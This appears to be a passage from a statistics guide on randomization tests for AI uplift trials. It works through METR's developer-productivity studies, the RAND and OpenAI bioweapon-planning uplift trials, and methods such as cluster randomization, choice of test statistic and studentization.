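Researchers sometimes have to randomize groups instead of individuals, which is called cluster randomization, because people at the same bench or in the same classroom may share the model's answers with each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization to match the way participants affect each other. When the trial randomized clusters, the analyst redraws the assignments by whole cluster.

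If a trial puts eight people in two rooms of four and flips one coin to decide which room gets the model, only two assignments are possible. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 0.5, no matter how far the AI room outscores the other. Nobody can tell from such a trial whether a difference came from the model or from the room, for example from a better instructor or a broken instrument.

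Shuffling the eight people without regard to room hides this problem. Suppose the model has no effect, but the people in one room score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and those in the other score 5, 6, 9 and 30. Half the time, the higher-scoring room is assigned the model by the coin flip, and this shuffle then gives a p-value of 1/70. The test therefore wrongly rejects at least 50% of the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time.

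When a trial randomizes whole rooms, adding people to each room doesn't increase the number of possible assignments. Eight rooms of 20 people, with four rooms in each arm, have 70 possible assignments, the same number as eight individuals split evenly. Six rooms, with three in each arm, have only 20 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. A researcher with only two rooms would do better to randomize individuals within each room, if there is some way to stop them from sharing with each other.

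### Randomizing tasks: METR's developer trial

Researchers can also randomize individual tasks instead of people. The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR recruited 16 developers to work on large software projects they already knew well, with an average of five years' experience on them. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then simulated a fair coin flip for each task to determine whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times and earned $150 an hour.

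The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues did not use a randomization test for this result. They fitted a regression,

log *T*ᵢ = α + β AIᵢ + δ log *F*ᵢ + εᵢ,

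where *T*ᵢ is the time task *i* took, AIᵢ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 otherwise, *F*ᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and εᵢ is the leftover variation. The percentage change is *e*^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecasts matter because the AI tasks happened to be a little harder: developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the others. The raw averages differ by 34%.

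To run a randomization test on the same data, the analyst would keep all the times and forecasts, flip 246 new coins, refit the regression and record β, then repeat this several thousand times. Three details of the trial complicate this:

- Becker and colleagues assigned 25 early tasks in blocks before switching to coin flips. The analyst has to reproduce the blocks for those tasks or leave their assignments as they were and redraw the other 221. (Leaving the 25 tasks out altogether gives a slowdown of 20%.)
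- For 27 tasks that nobody had finished reviewing, the researchers filled in the missing review time with the average for the same condition. Those averages depend on the assignment, so the analyst must recalculate them after every redraw.
- Some developers are faster than others. Shuffling the labels within each developer conditions on how many AI tasks each person got, and keeps differences between people from adding noise.

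The confidence interval implies a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. With this many tasks, a randomization test of the same β should give a similar p-value.

The sharp null here is that allowing AI would not have changed how long any of the 246 tasks took. It concerns the effect of allowing AI rather than using it, because developers could ignore the tools even when they were allowed. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers did not prompt an AI model in about 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed.

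A developer's tasks can also affect each other. Someone who learns part of the code on one task may work faster on the next, with or without AI. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after seeing the assignments. If they did the no-AI tasks first, while fresh, the AI tasks would take longer even if the tools made no difference. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but could not rule it out. The randomization test remains exact for the broader hypothesis that no pattern of assignments would have changed any task's time, but rejecting that hypothesis would not separate the effect of the tools from that of the order.

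### Why 246 tasks are not 246 people

One developer completed 28 tasks, 15 with AI and 13 without. There are about 37 million ways to assign those labels, so this developer's data could in principle give a p-value as low as one in 37 million. A p-value that small would be overwhelming evidence that AI changed this developer's times, but almost no evidence that it changes other developers' times.

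The same limit applies to the full trial. Suppose the true effect of AI varies between developers with a standard deviation of τ, and the trial samples *J* developers who each do the same number of tasks. The variance of the estimated average effect for developers in general is then roughly

τ²/*J* + *v*/*N*,

where *N* is the number of tasks and *v* is the noise per task. More tasks shrink only the second term. If τ were 20 percentage points, 16 developers would leave a standard error of at least 5 points, however many tasks they did. In METR's trial the tasks were also unevenly spread: six of the 16 developers supplied 130 of the 246.

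Becker and colleagues checked how much this matters by resampling developers and then tasks within developers, which gave a somewhat wider interval. That method still treats the 16 developers as a random sample of a larger group, but they were volunteers. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what repeat trials might find. If their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do, 95% of them would fall between a 55% reduction in time and a 193% increase. The range is wide mostly because of the assumed variation between trials, which can't be estimated from a single trial.

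Randomizing whole developers would not solve the shortage of people. With eight of the 16 developers in each arm, there would be 12,870 possible assignments, and the analyst would have to reassign all of a developer's tasks together, as with the rooms.

### The tasks developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025. It included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's problems. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

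METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable estimates of the real effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers declined to take part, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably led more of them to do so. METR concludes that the trial likely understates the speed-up.

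The randomization test is still exact for the tasks developers submitted if they held others back before randomization, but the submitted tasks exclude many of the ones where AI would have helped most. Abandoning a task after randomization is a problem for the test, because the assignment then influences which results the analyst has. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and repeating the random assignment cannot recover those completion times.

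One alternative METR lists is to randomize developers instead of tasks. That would remove some of the incentive to hold tasks back, but more people might refuse to join, and the trial would have less power to detect an effect. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because nobody could choose the task and everyone had a model, participants had no tasks to hold back. In a randomization test of this pilot, the analyst would redraw the participants' model assignments.

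### Drawing again for balance

In METR's first trial, the AI-allowed tasks had slightly longer forecast completion times by chance. Researchers who notice such an imbalance before work starts may want to discard the assignment and draw another. This is called rerandomization, and it is legitimate if they write down the rule for accepting a draw and the analyst applies the same rule to every redraw in the randomization test.

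The redraw rule can raise or lower the p-value. In the eight-person trial, suppose the researchers redraw until each arm has two high screeners. Of the 70 equal splits, 36 pass, and the p-value is 0.083, the same as with strata. Now suppose they redraw only when the AI arm has fewer high screeners than the comparison arm. This rule accepts 53 splits, including all nine that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the correct p-value is 9/53, or 0.170. A free shuffle would give 0.129 and overstate the evidence, because it ignores that the rule favours the AI arm.

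A very strict rule leaves few acceptable assignments. If only the actual split and its mirror image pass, the trial is no more informative than the two-room example. If the researchers kept drawing assignments until the arms "looked right", without a written rule, the analyst can't repeat the assignment procedure.

### People who arrive over time

Rerandomization requires a complete list of participants at the start, but many trials enrol people over weeks or months. If a fair coin flip assigned each arrival, the analyst can redraw the flips, or shuffle the assignments among all participants to keep the arm sizes fixed. This works even if later arrivals are more skilled, because they were no more likely than earlier ones to get the model.

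If the odds of assignment change during a trial, the analyst has to redraw assignments within each period. For example, a trial that gives the model to half of its early participants and three quarters of its later ones has, in effect, two strata with unequal shares. Many trials use small blocks instead, assigning two of every four arrivals to each arm. The analyst then shuffles within each block of four.

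Some trials use assignment rules that depend on earlier assignments. Suppose a trial flips a fair coin for each arrival unless one arm is ahead by two people, in which case the next person goes to the other arm. The sequence "AI, AI, comparison" has probability 1/4, because the third assignment is forced, while "AI, comparison, AI" has probability 1/8. Because the possible assignments are not equally likely, the p-value is the total probability of the assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, rather than the fraction of assignments that do. In practice, the analyst simulates the rule thousands of times, from the first arrival to the last, and uses the Monte Carlo formula as before. This requires the order of arrival and the exact rule, so a trial should publish both with its results.

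## Choosing a test statistic when outcomes are skewed

Once the redraws follow the trial's own assignment rule, the analyst has to choose a statistic to calculate from each one. The examples so far have mostly used the difference in means, but the test is exact for any statistic, even the ratio of the two arms' variances. If access changed nobody's result, the scores would be the same under every assignment, so any statistic calculated from the scores and the assignment has a known reference distribution. The choice of statistic affects power, which is the chance of rejecting the sharp null when it is false, and determines which kinds of effect the test can detect.

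In the eight-person trial, the AI arm scored 1, 6, 9 and 30 and the comparison arm scored 2, 3, 4 and 5. Five common statistics give five different one-sided p-values:

| Statistic | Observed value | Assignments at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 8 | 9 of 70 | 0.129 |
| Difference in mean logarithms | 0.65 | 16 of 70 | 0.229 |
| Sum of the AI arm's ranks | 22 | 12 of 70 | 0.171 |
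| Difference in trimmed means | 4 | 7 of 70 | 0.100 |
| AI-arm members scoring 6 or more | 3 | 5 of 70 | 0.071 |

All five are valid, and they differ because each statistic orders the 70 assignments differently. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is as far below 2 as 15 is below 30, so person E's score of 1 counts heavily against the AI arm. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest score in each arm, which removes both the 1 and the 30. The rank sum replaces each score with its rank, from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest). The AI arm has ranks 1, 6, 7 and 8, which add up to 22. A rank sum of 22 means that the AI member has the higher score in 12 of the 16 possible pairings of one person from each arm.

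### One extreme score

Raising person H's score from 30 to 300 changes none of the five p-values, and the one for the difference in means stays at 9/70. Every assignment with a difference in means at least as large as the observed one has H in the AI arm, so a higher score for H raises all of those differences equally.

The usual textbook method behaves differently. Welch's t-test divides the difference in means by its estimated standard error:

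*t* = (mean of AI arm − mean of comparison arm) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀),

where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the two arms' standard deviations and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are their sizes. With a score of 30, *t* is 8/6.42, or 1.25. With 300 it is 75.5/73.7, or 1.02, and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.15 to 0.19. The AI arm did better, yet the evidence appears weaker, because the extreme score raises the standard error along with the mean. If one score *x* dwarfs the rest of its arm, the arm's mean is about *x*/*n* and its standard error is also about *x*/*n*, so *t* approaches 1 however large *x* becomes.

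A randomization test of the difference in means is exact even when outcomes are skewed, but it can have little power. If one participant's score is larger than all the others combined, the arm with that participant has the higher mean. Half the time this is the comparison arm, and the one-sided p-value is then at least 0.5, however much the model helped everyone else. A rank sum or trimmed mean limits the influence of any one participant and could still detect the gain.

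### Amounts, ratios and ranks

Logarithms are often a good choice for moderately skewed scores with no zeros, because an effect that multiplies everyone's score becomes a constant shift on the log scale. Suppose the log scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about one person in six scores more than 2.7 times the median. Suppose access to the model multiplies everyone's score by the same modest factor. For the same power, a large trial then needs about 105 people analysed with ranks, or 172 analysed with raw means, for every 100 analysed with mean logs.

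Ranks do nearly as well as logs here because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the scores. They are a sensible default when the analyst expects a broad improvement but doesn't know the shape of the scores. However, they record only who did better, not by how much. Suppose an AI arm scores 4, 5, 6 and 7 and a comparison arm scores 1, 2, 3 and 30. The AI score is higher in 12 of the 16 pairings, but the AI arm has the lower mean, 5.5 against 9. This matters for decision rules such as Gupta and colleagues' rule, which combines a rank test for significance with a minimum gain in average points.

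Scores of zero complicate the use of both logarithms and ranks. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so analysts often add a constant to every score first, and the p-value can depend on the constant. If the constant is very small, the logarithms of the zero scores are so far below the rest that the test mostly compares how many people in each arm scored zero. With ranks, participants who tie at zero all get the average of the ranks they share. If most participants score zero, comparing rank sums is also close to comparing how many people in each arm scored zero.

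The trimmed mean can miss every success on a hard task. If three of 20 people in the AI arm succeed and everyone else in the trial scores zero, dropping the top and bottom fifth of each arm removes all three successes and leaves a difference of zero between the arms. In a trial about misuse, the few people who do extremely well may be the ones who matter most. A difference in means or a count of high scorers would keep them in the comparison.

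Easy tasks can cause a ceiling effect. If most people in both arms get full marks, the means are close together and most ranks are tied, so switching from a difference in means to a rank statistic recovers little power. The arms may still differ in how long people took to reach full marks.

### Unfinished tasks

Time is a natural outcome for such tasks, but some people will not finish before the limit. Comparing only the finishers would be misleading, because access to the model may change who finishes. The restricted mean time avoids this by counting everyone who didn't finish as having used the full time allowed. It is the average of min(*T*, *L*), where *T* is the time a person needs and *L* is the time limit.

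Suppose eight people, four in each arm, have up to eight hours to finish a task. Two people in the AI arm finish, after 2 and 3 hours, and two in the comparison arm finish, after 5 and 7 hours. The restricted mean times are 5.25 hours in the AI arm and 7 in the comparison arm. Of the 70 possible assignments, 15 favour the AI arm by at least this 1.75-hour difference, so the p-value is 0.214. If the test statistic is instead the difference in the number of finishers, the observed difference is zero and the p-value is 53/70, or 0.757.

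The restricted mean does not measure how long the unfinished tasks would have taken. It also loses its advantage if almost nobody finishes, because nearly everyone then has the same value.

### Pass or fail: Fisher's exact test

For a pass-or-fail outcome, the randomization test is Fisher's exact test. Under the sharp null, the same people would pass whatever their assignment, so the total number of passes *s* is fixed and only their division between the arms varies. If *n* of *N* people go to the AI arm, the probability that it contains exactly *k* of the passes is

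C(*s*, *k*) × C(*N* − *s*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The one-sided p-value adds up these probabilities for the observed *k* and every larger value. When the arm sizes are fixed, the difference in pass rates, their ratio and the odds ratio all rise with *k*, so they all give this same p-value.

If a pass in the eight-person trial means scoring at least 6, three people pass, all in the AI arm. The probability of that is C(3, 3) × C(5, 1)/70 = 5/70, the 0.071 in the table. Other pass marks give very different answers:

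| Pass mark | AI arm passes | Comparison arm passes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.243 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Cutting a graded score at a pass mark discards information, since a 6 and a 30 both become a pass, and this usually lowers power. If scores are bell-shaped and access shifts them by a small constant, a pass/fail analysis needs about 1.6 times as many people for the same power when half of them pass, and about 2.9 times as many when one in ten does. When few people pass, the result may not reach significance at the 0.05 level even if every pass is in the AI arm. In a trial with 20 people per arm, four passes, all in the AI arm, give a p-value of 0.053, and five give 0.024.

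A pass mark is still the right choice when it reflects a real difference in outcome, such as whether a protocol works. If the mark is arbitrary, the graded score is usually better.

### Adjusting for earlier skill

Participants' scores differ mostly for reasons unrelated to the AI model, and adjusting for information collected before the trial can remove some of that variation. The analyst predicts each score from this information, ignoring the assignment, and then compares the average prediction error in each arm. Under the sharp null, the assignment changes neither the scores nor the prediction errors, so the test remains exact even if the predictions are poor.

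Suppose again that four people with low screening results produced 1, 2, 3 and 6 items and four with high results produced 4, 5, 9 and 30. This time, the researchers chose any four of the eight at random for the AI arm. Subtracting each screening group's average (3 and 12) leaves errors of −2, −1, 0 and 3 for the low screeners and −8, −7, −3 and 18 for the high screeners. The observed difference between the arms is still 8 because each arm has two people from each group. But only six of the 70 possible assignments now give a difference at least that large, so the p-value falls from 0.129 to 0.086.

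Adjustment helps most when the earlier measure closely predicts the score. It does little about a single extreme result that the earlier data didn't predict, and it can't distinguish between people who all scored zero or all got full marks. An analyst can also combine adjustment with another statistic, for example by ranking the prediction errors.

### The RAND trial of 2024

Early uplift trials relied mainly on t-tests. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND study in which 12 teams of three planned a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. Experts rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 to 9, and the overall score was the square root of the product of the two ratings. A plan rated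 3 and 3 therefore scored higher than one rated 5 and 1, which reflects that an attack needs both parts to work.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52. Mouton and colleagues compared the two groups with a t-test (p = 0.64) and published all 12 scores, so readers can run a randomization test themselves. If each of the three teams in a scenario was equally likely to be the internet-only team, there were 3⁴ = 81 possible assignments across the four scenarios. Of these, 53 give a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction, for a p-value of 0.65. The two p-values are close, as expected, because the scores contain no extreme outliers.

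The randomization test would have been more useful for the study's separate comparisons of each model with the internet. If the other model's teams keep their assignments, each comparison has only 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125. Neither comparison could have reached 0.05 in a randomization test, even if the model's team had done much better in every scenario. The t-tests gave p-values of 0.87 and 0.25, while the randomization tests give 0.875 (14/16) and 0.375 (6/16).

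Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. The numbers alone only weakly support this, because the researchers estimated that the study could detect only differences of about one point or more. A team of experienced model users, added later, had the highest score, 5.24, which the researchers attributed mainly to its careful reading of the scientific literature. Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to a model. Matching teams on experience before assigning them would probably have increased power more than any change of test statistic.

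### OpenAI's trial of 100 people

OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Each person did five tasks on creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and the researchers also recorded how long the tasks took and how difficult people found them. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and by 0.25 among students.

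OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each measure, task and group, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found nothing significant. Rank-sum tests led to the same conclusion. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, so if the correction covered them all, a p-value had to be below 0.001 to count as significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

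The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the study's obvious question was whether the model made people more accurate, and that the correction hid the answer. He is largely right, because a correction is appropriate when any of 50 results could trigger an alarm, but researchers with one main question can choose one main test in advance. OpenAI itself noted that in this setting a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

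Marcus also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached 8 out of 10, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, which has a probability of 1/32. That calculation is wrong because the same people did all five tasks. If the most skilled experts happened to be in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task. In a randomization test, the analyst keeps each person's five scores together when reassigning people to arms, so the reference distribution includes this dependence.

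On one of these tasks, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the passing mark, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus described this as a fourfold increase, but Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.174. OpenAI also found no significant difference using Barnard's test, which treats the arms as samples from two populations and does not fix the total number of passes.

A better main analysis would have been a single randomization test of total accuracy that redrew assignments separately among experts and students. For the individual tasks, a maximum statistic would have limited false positives while losing less power than Bonferroni, because it accounts for the correlation between tasks. OpenAI released its raw data, so others can still run both tests.

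No choice of test statistic could fix the scoring, however. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task. As Walsh (2024) observed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who found nothing useful. This scoring rule pushes scores toward the bottom of the scale and hides partial gains.

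### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

More recent work uses models that account for repeated answers from the same people. In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them had no science background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and programming experience, and typically did one coding or design task each in a randomly assigned condition.

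People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On a virology test, average scores were 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without, and on one coding task they were 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. The exception was a virology design task, where scores were 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. Everyone received the key scientific paper for that task, so the models had less to add.

Zhang and colleagues describe the overall result as 4.16 times greater accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (correct divided by incorrect). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%.

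An odds ratio like this usually comes from a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each participant and each question its own adjustment and assumes that the adjustments follow a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues describe such models for their analysis of how participants wrote, with several substitute methods in case they could not fit a model. Mixed-effects models use all the answers and account for differences in participants' ability and question difficulty, but their assumptions are hard to check with few people. The nearly 400 answers in the written tasks came from ten participants, so they provide only ten observations of how people differ.

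For the 47 people on the coding and design tasks, a randomization test would not have depended on those assumptions. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, the analyst would randomly reassign people to conditions within each task, then average the differences between conditions across tasks. With about 15 people per task, a single task allows more than 6,000 equal or nearly equal splits. The analyst could also use the estimated effect from a mixed-effects model as the statistic, refitting the model after each reassignment.

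A separate coin flip could have decided whether each of the ten people who alternated on a fixed schedule started with or without AI. This would have barely changed the design, and the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments would have made a randomization test possible.

### Why the choice must come first

These p-values are exact only if the results did not influence the choice of statistic. Suppose the analyst sees the scores from the eight-person trial and then decides to count how many people in the AI arm scored 1, 6, 9 or 30. The count is four, and only the actual assignment gives four, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. An analyst who chooses the statistic after seeing the scores can get this p-value from any trial with eight different scores, even if the model had no effect.

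Choices in real trials are less blatant but have the same effect. Someone who tried all five statistics in the first table and reported only the smallest p-value would report 0.071. A researcher can validly use all five by listing them beforehand and treating the smallest p-value as the test statistic. Seven of the 70 assignments give a smallest p-value of 5/70 or less, so the correct p-value is 7/70, or 0.100.

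The trial's plan should therefore name the outcome and the statistic, and specify details such as the pass mark, the share of scores to trim and whether the test is one-sided. Researchers who can't predict how the scores will be distributed can instead pool all the scores with the arm labels hidden, check how many are zero or extreme, and choose the statistic before anyone reveals the labels. Under the sharp null, the pooled scores would be the same for every assignment, so a choice based on them alone leaves the test exact.

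## Testing the average effect when the arms differ in spread

Every statistic discussed so far gives an exact test of the sharp null, but people deciding whether to release a model often care more about whether access raises scores on average. If access raises some participants' scores and lowers others' by the same total amount, rejecting the sharp null is correct, but reading the rejection as evidence of average uplift is a mistake. At a nominal 5% level, this mistake can happen far more or far less than 5% of the time, depending on which arm is larger and which has more spread.

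### Two variances for the same difference

Suppose *n*₁ people get the model and *n*₀ do not, with *n* people in total. Let *S*₁² be the variance of all *n* scores with the model, *S*₀² the variance of all *n* scores without it, and *S*τ² the variance of the individual effects *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0). Write *Z*ᵢ = 1 if person *i* is in the AI arm and 0 otherwise. The difference in means, *d*, is then

*d* = Σ *Z*ᵢ*c*ᵢ − constant, where *c*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ(1)/*n*₁ + *Y*ᵢ(0)/*n*₀.

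So *d* varies only through the sum of *c*ᵢ over a random choice of *n*₁ people out of *n*. Such a sum has variance (*n*₁*n*₀/*n*) × *S*c², where *S*c² is the variance of the *c*ᵢ:

*S*c² = *S*₁²/*n*₁² + *S*₀²/*n*₀² + 2*S*₁₀/(*n*₁*n*₀).

Here *S*₁₀ is the covariance between people's two potential outcomes, and 2*S*₁₀ = *S*₁² + *S*₀² − *S*τ². Substituting gives Neyman's formula from 1923:

true variance of *d* = *S*₁²/*n*₁ + *S*₀²/*n*₀ − *S*τ²/*n*.

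The randomization test uses a different variance. Under the sharp null, the analyst treats the observed scores as fixed, so both potential outcomes have the variance *s*² of all the observed scores pooled together, and the effects don't vary. Neyman's formula then reduces to *s*²(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀). In a large trial, the pooled variance is roughly

*s*² ≈ (*n*₁/*n*)*S*₁² + (*n*₀/*n*)*S*₀² + (*n*₁*n*₀/*n*²)*d*²,

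because a share *n*₁/*n* of the scores come from the AI arm and any gap between the arms adds spread of its own. Multiplying out gives

variance of the reference distribution ≈ *S*₁²/*n*₀ + *S*₀²/*n*₁ + *d*²/*n*.

The last term is negligible in a large trial if the average effect is zero. The important difference is that the arm sizes have swapped places, as Ding and Dasgupta (2016) point out in *A randomization-based perspective of analysis of variance*. In the real trial, the widely spread AI scores are always averaged over the *n*₁ people in the AI arm. In the shuffles, those scores can land in either arm, and more of them land in the larger one, where each score has less effect on the mean.

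### A trial with 50 people in one arm and 100 in the other

Suppose 50 people get the model and 100 do not, and scores have a standard deviation of 3 with the model and 1 without it. Leaving out the last term, the true variance is 9/50 + 1/100 = 0.19. The reference distribution has a variance of 9/100 + 1/50 = 0.11, so it is too narrow and gives ordinary differences between the arms p-values that are too small.

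A two-sided 5% test rejects when *d* is more than 1.96 × √0.11 = 0.65 from zero. The real standard deviation of *d* is √0.19 = 0.44, so the test rejects about 13.6% of the time even if the average effect is zero.

That figure applies if the 150 people are a random sample from a large population and the question is about the population's average. For a fixed group of 150, the last term of Neyman's formula lowers the variance by an amount that depends on the correlation between the two potential outcomes, which no trial can observe. The effects vary least when the same people would do best under both conditions. In that case, *S*τ is 3 − 1 = 2, the true variance is 0.19 − 4/150 = 0.163, and the test rejects 10.8% of the time. If the two outcomes were uncorrelated, it would reject about 6.4% of the time.

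Changing the arm sizes changes the answer completely:

| People with AI | People without | True variance, before the last term | Reference variance | Rejection rate, sampled population | Rejection rate, fixed group (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.190 | 0.110 | 13.6% | 10.8% |
| 75 | 75 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.110 | 0.190 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

With 100 people in the AI arm, the test becomes too cautious and will miss real uplift. RAND's 2024 trial also had a larger AI arm, with eight teams using a model and four without. If access to a model widens the spread of results, a trial like this tends to miss uplift, which is the more worrying error when testing whether a model is dangerous. If the AI arm has the smaller spread, as it may on an easy task, the test will too often find an average effect where there is none.

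### Ding's paradox

Because the sharp null implies the weak null, evidence against the weak null should also be evidence against the sharp null. But Ding showed that, with the usual tests, an analyst can often reject the weak null and fail to reject the sharp null on the same data.

The comparison is between the randomization test of *d* and Neyman's test, which divides *d* by √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀) and looks up the result in a normal table. In large trials the two differ only in the variance they use. Subtracting one from the other gives

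reference variance − Neyman's variance ≈ (1/*n*₀ − 1/*n*₁)(*S*₁² − *S*₀²) + *d*²/*n*.

Making the arms equal in size removes the first term but leaves *d*²/*n*, which is positive whenever there is a gap. A real effect therefore widens the distribution that the analyst compares it with. In Ding's simulation of 100 people in arms of equal size, Neyman's test rejected in 512 of 1,000 random assignments and the randomization test in 497. The randomization test never rejected when Neyman's did not.

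That gap is negligible, but the gap was too large to ignore when the treated arm had 70 people and the larger spread, and the other arm had 30. Neyman's test rejected 70 times in 1,000. The randomization test rejected 8 times, well below the nominal 50, even though the sharp null was false.

There is no logical contradiction, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true. But when a trial has unequal arms, a large p-value from a plain randomization test is not a good reason to set aside a confidence interval that excludes zero.

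### Dividing by the standard error

The standard repair is to studentize, which means replacing *d* with the *t* from Welch's test, in which *s*₁² and *s*₀² are the sample variances in the two arms:

*t* = *d* / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀).

The analyst recalculates *t*, including both arms' variances, for every redrawn assignment, then finds where the observed *t* falls among these values instead of looking it up in a table.

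Suppose the trial with arms of 50 and 100 people gives a difference of 0.8, with sample standard deviations of 3 and 1 respectively. The plain test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. The studentized test gives about 0.07, because the observed difference is only 0.8/0.436 = 1.84 standard errors from zero.

The method works because each redrawn difference now has its own standard error underneath it. In a large trial, the reference distribution of *t* is close to a standard normal curve, whatever the arm sizes. When the weak null is true, the real *t* is also roughly normal, with variance

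(*S*₁²/*n*₁ + *S*₀²/*n*₀ − *S*τ²/*n*) / (*S*₁²/*n*₁ + *S*₀²/*n*₀),

which can't exceed 1. The reference distribution is therefore at least as wide as it needs to be. In the example, the rejection rate for a fixed group falls from as much as 10.8% to at most 3.5%.

Wu and Ding (2018) proved this in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* and extended it to stratified and clustered trials. The studentized test is exact for the sharp null at any sample size, as randomization tests are with any statistic. For the weak null, its false-positive rate is guaranteed to be at or below the nominal level only in the limit of large trials. Looking up *t* in a normal table has the same large-sample guarantee but is not exact for the sharp null, so an analyst who can run a few thousand redraws has little reason to use the table.

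The same idea applies beyond two arms. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2024) reviews many settings in which a randomization test fails even in large samples. Scaling the statistic can often fix this, provided the scaling removes unknown features, such as the arms' variances, from the statistic's large-sample distribution.

For three or more arms, the textbook statistic is F, which compares the spread between arm means with a single pooled variance. Ding and Dasgupta simulated trials with arms of 30, 20 and 10 people and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, so that the smallest arm was the noisiest. With all three averages equal, a randomization test of F at the 5% level rejected 13.3% of the time, and 18.9% when the standard deviations were 1, 3 and 5. Their alternative, X², weights each arm's mean by the arm's size divided by its variance, and it rejected 5.2% and 4.8% of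 the time in the same two settings. Wu and Ding warn that with more than two arms, equal arm sizes don't guarantee that F will avoid rejecting too often.

Studentizing can greatly reduce power. When Ding and Dasgupta simulated arms with different averages and made the largest arm the noisiest, F detected the difference 63% of the time with 60 people and X² only 18%. The noisiest arm also had the highest average in that simulation, and X² gives noisy arms less weight. When the smallest arm was the noisiest, X² did better, detecting the difference 49% of the time against 36% for F. An uplift trial may well resemble the unfavourable case, with the highest average and the most spread in the AI arm. That is a reason to design the trial with arms of equal size rather than to go back to F.

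### Why studentizing changes nothing in a balanced trial

In a two-arm trial with *m* people in each arm, the studentized test and the plain test always give the same p-value.

Under the sharp null, the scores stay fixed when the analyst redraws the assignment, so their total squared distance from the overall mean, *Q*, is fixed too. That total splits into spread within the arms and spread between them:

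*Q* = (*m* − 1)(*s*₁² + *s*₀²) + *md*²/2.

Solving for *s*₁² + *s*₀² and putting it into the formula for *t* gives

*t* = *d* / √[(*Q* − *md*²/2) / (*m*(*m* − 1))].

Only *d* on the right-hand side varies between assignments. As *d* moves away from zero, the top of the fraction grows and the bottom shrinks, so *t* rises whenever *d* does. Sorting the assignments by *t* therefore gives the same order as sorting by *d*, and the p-value depends only on that order.

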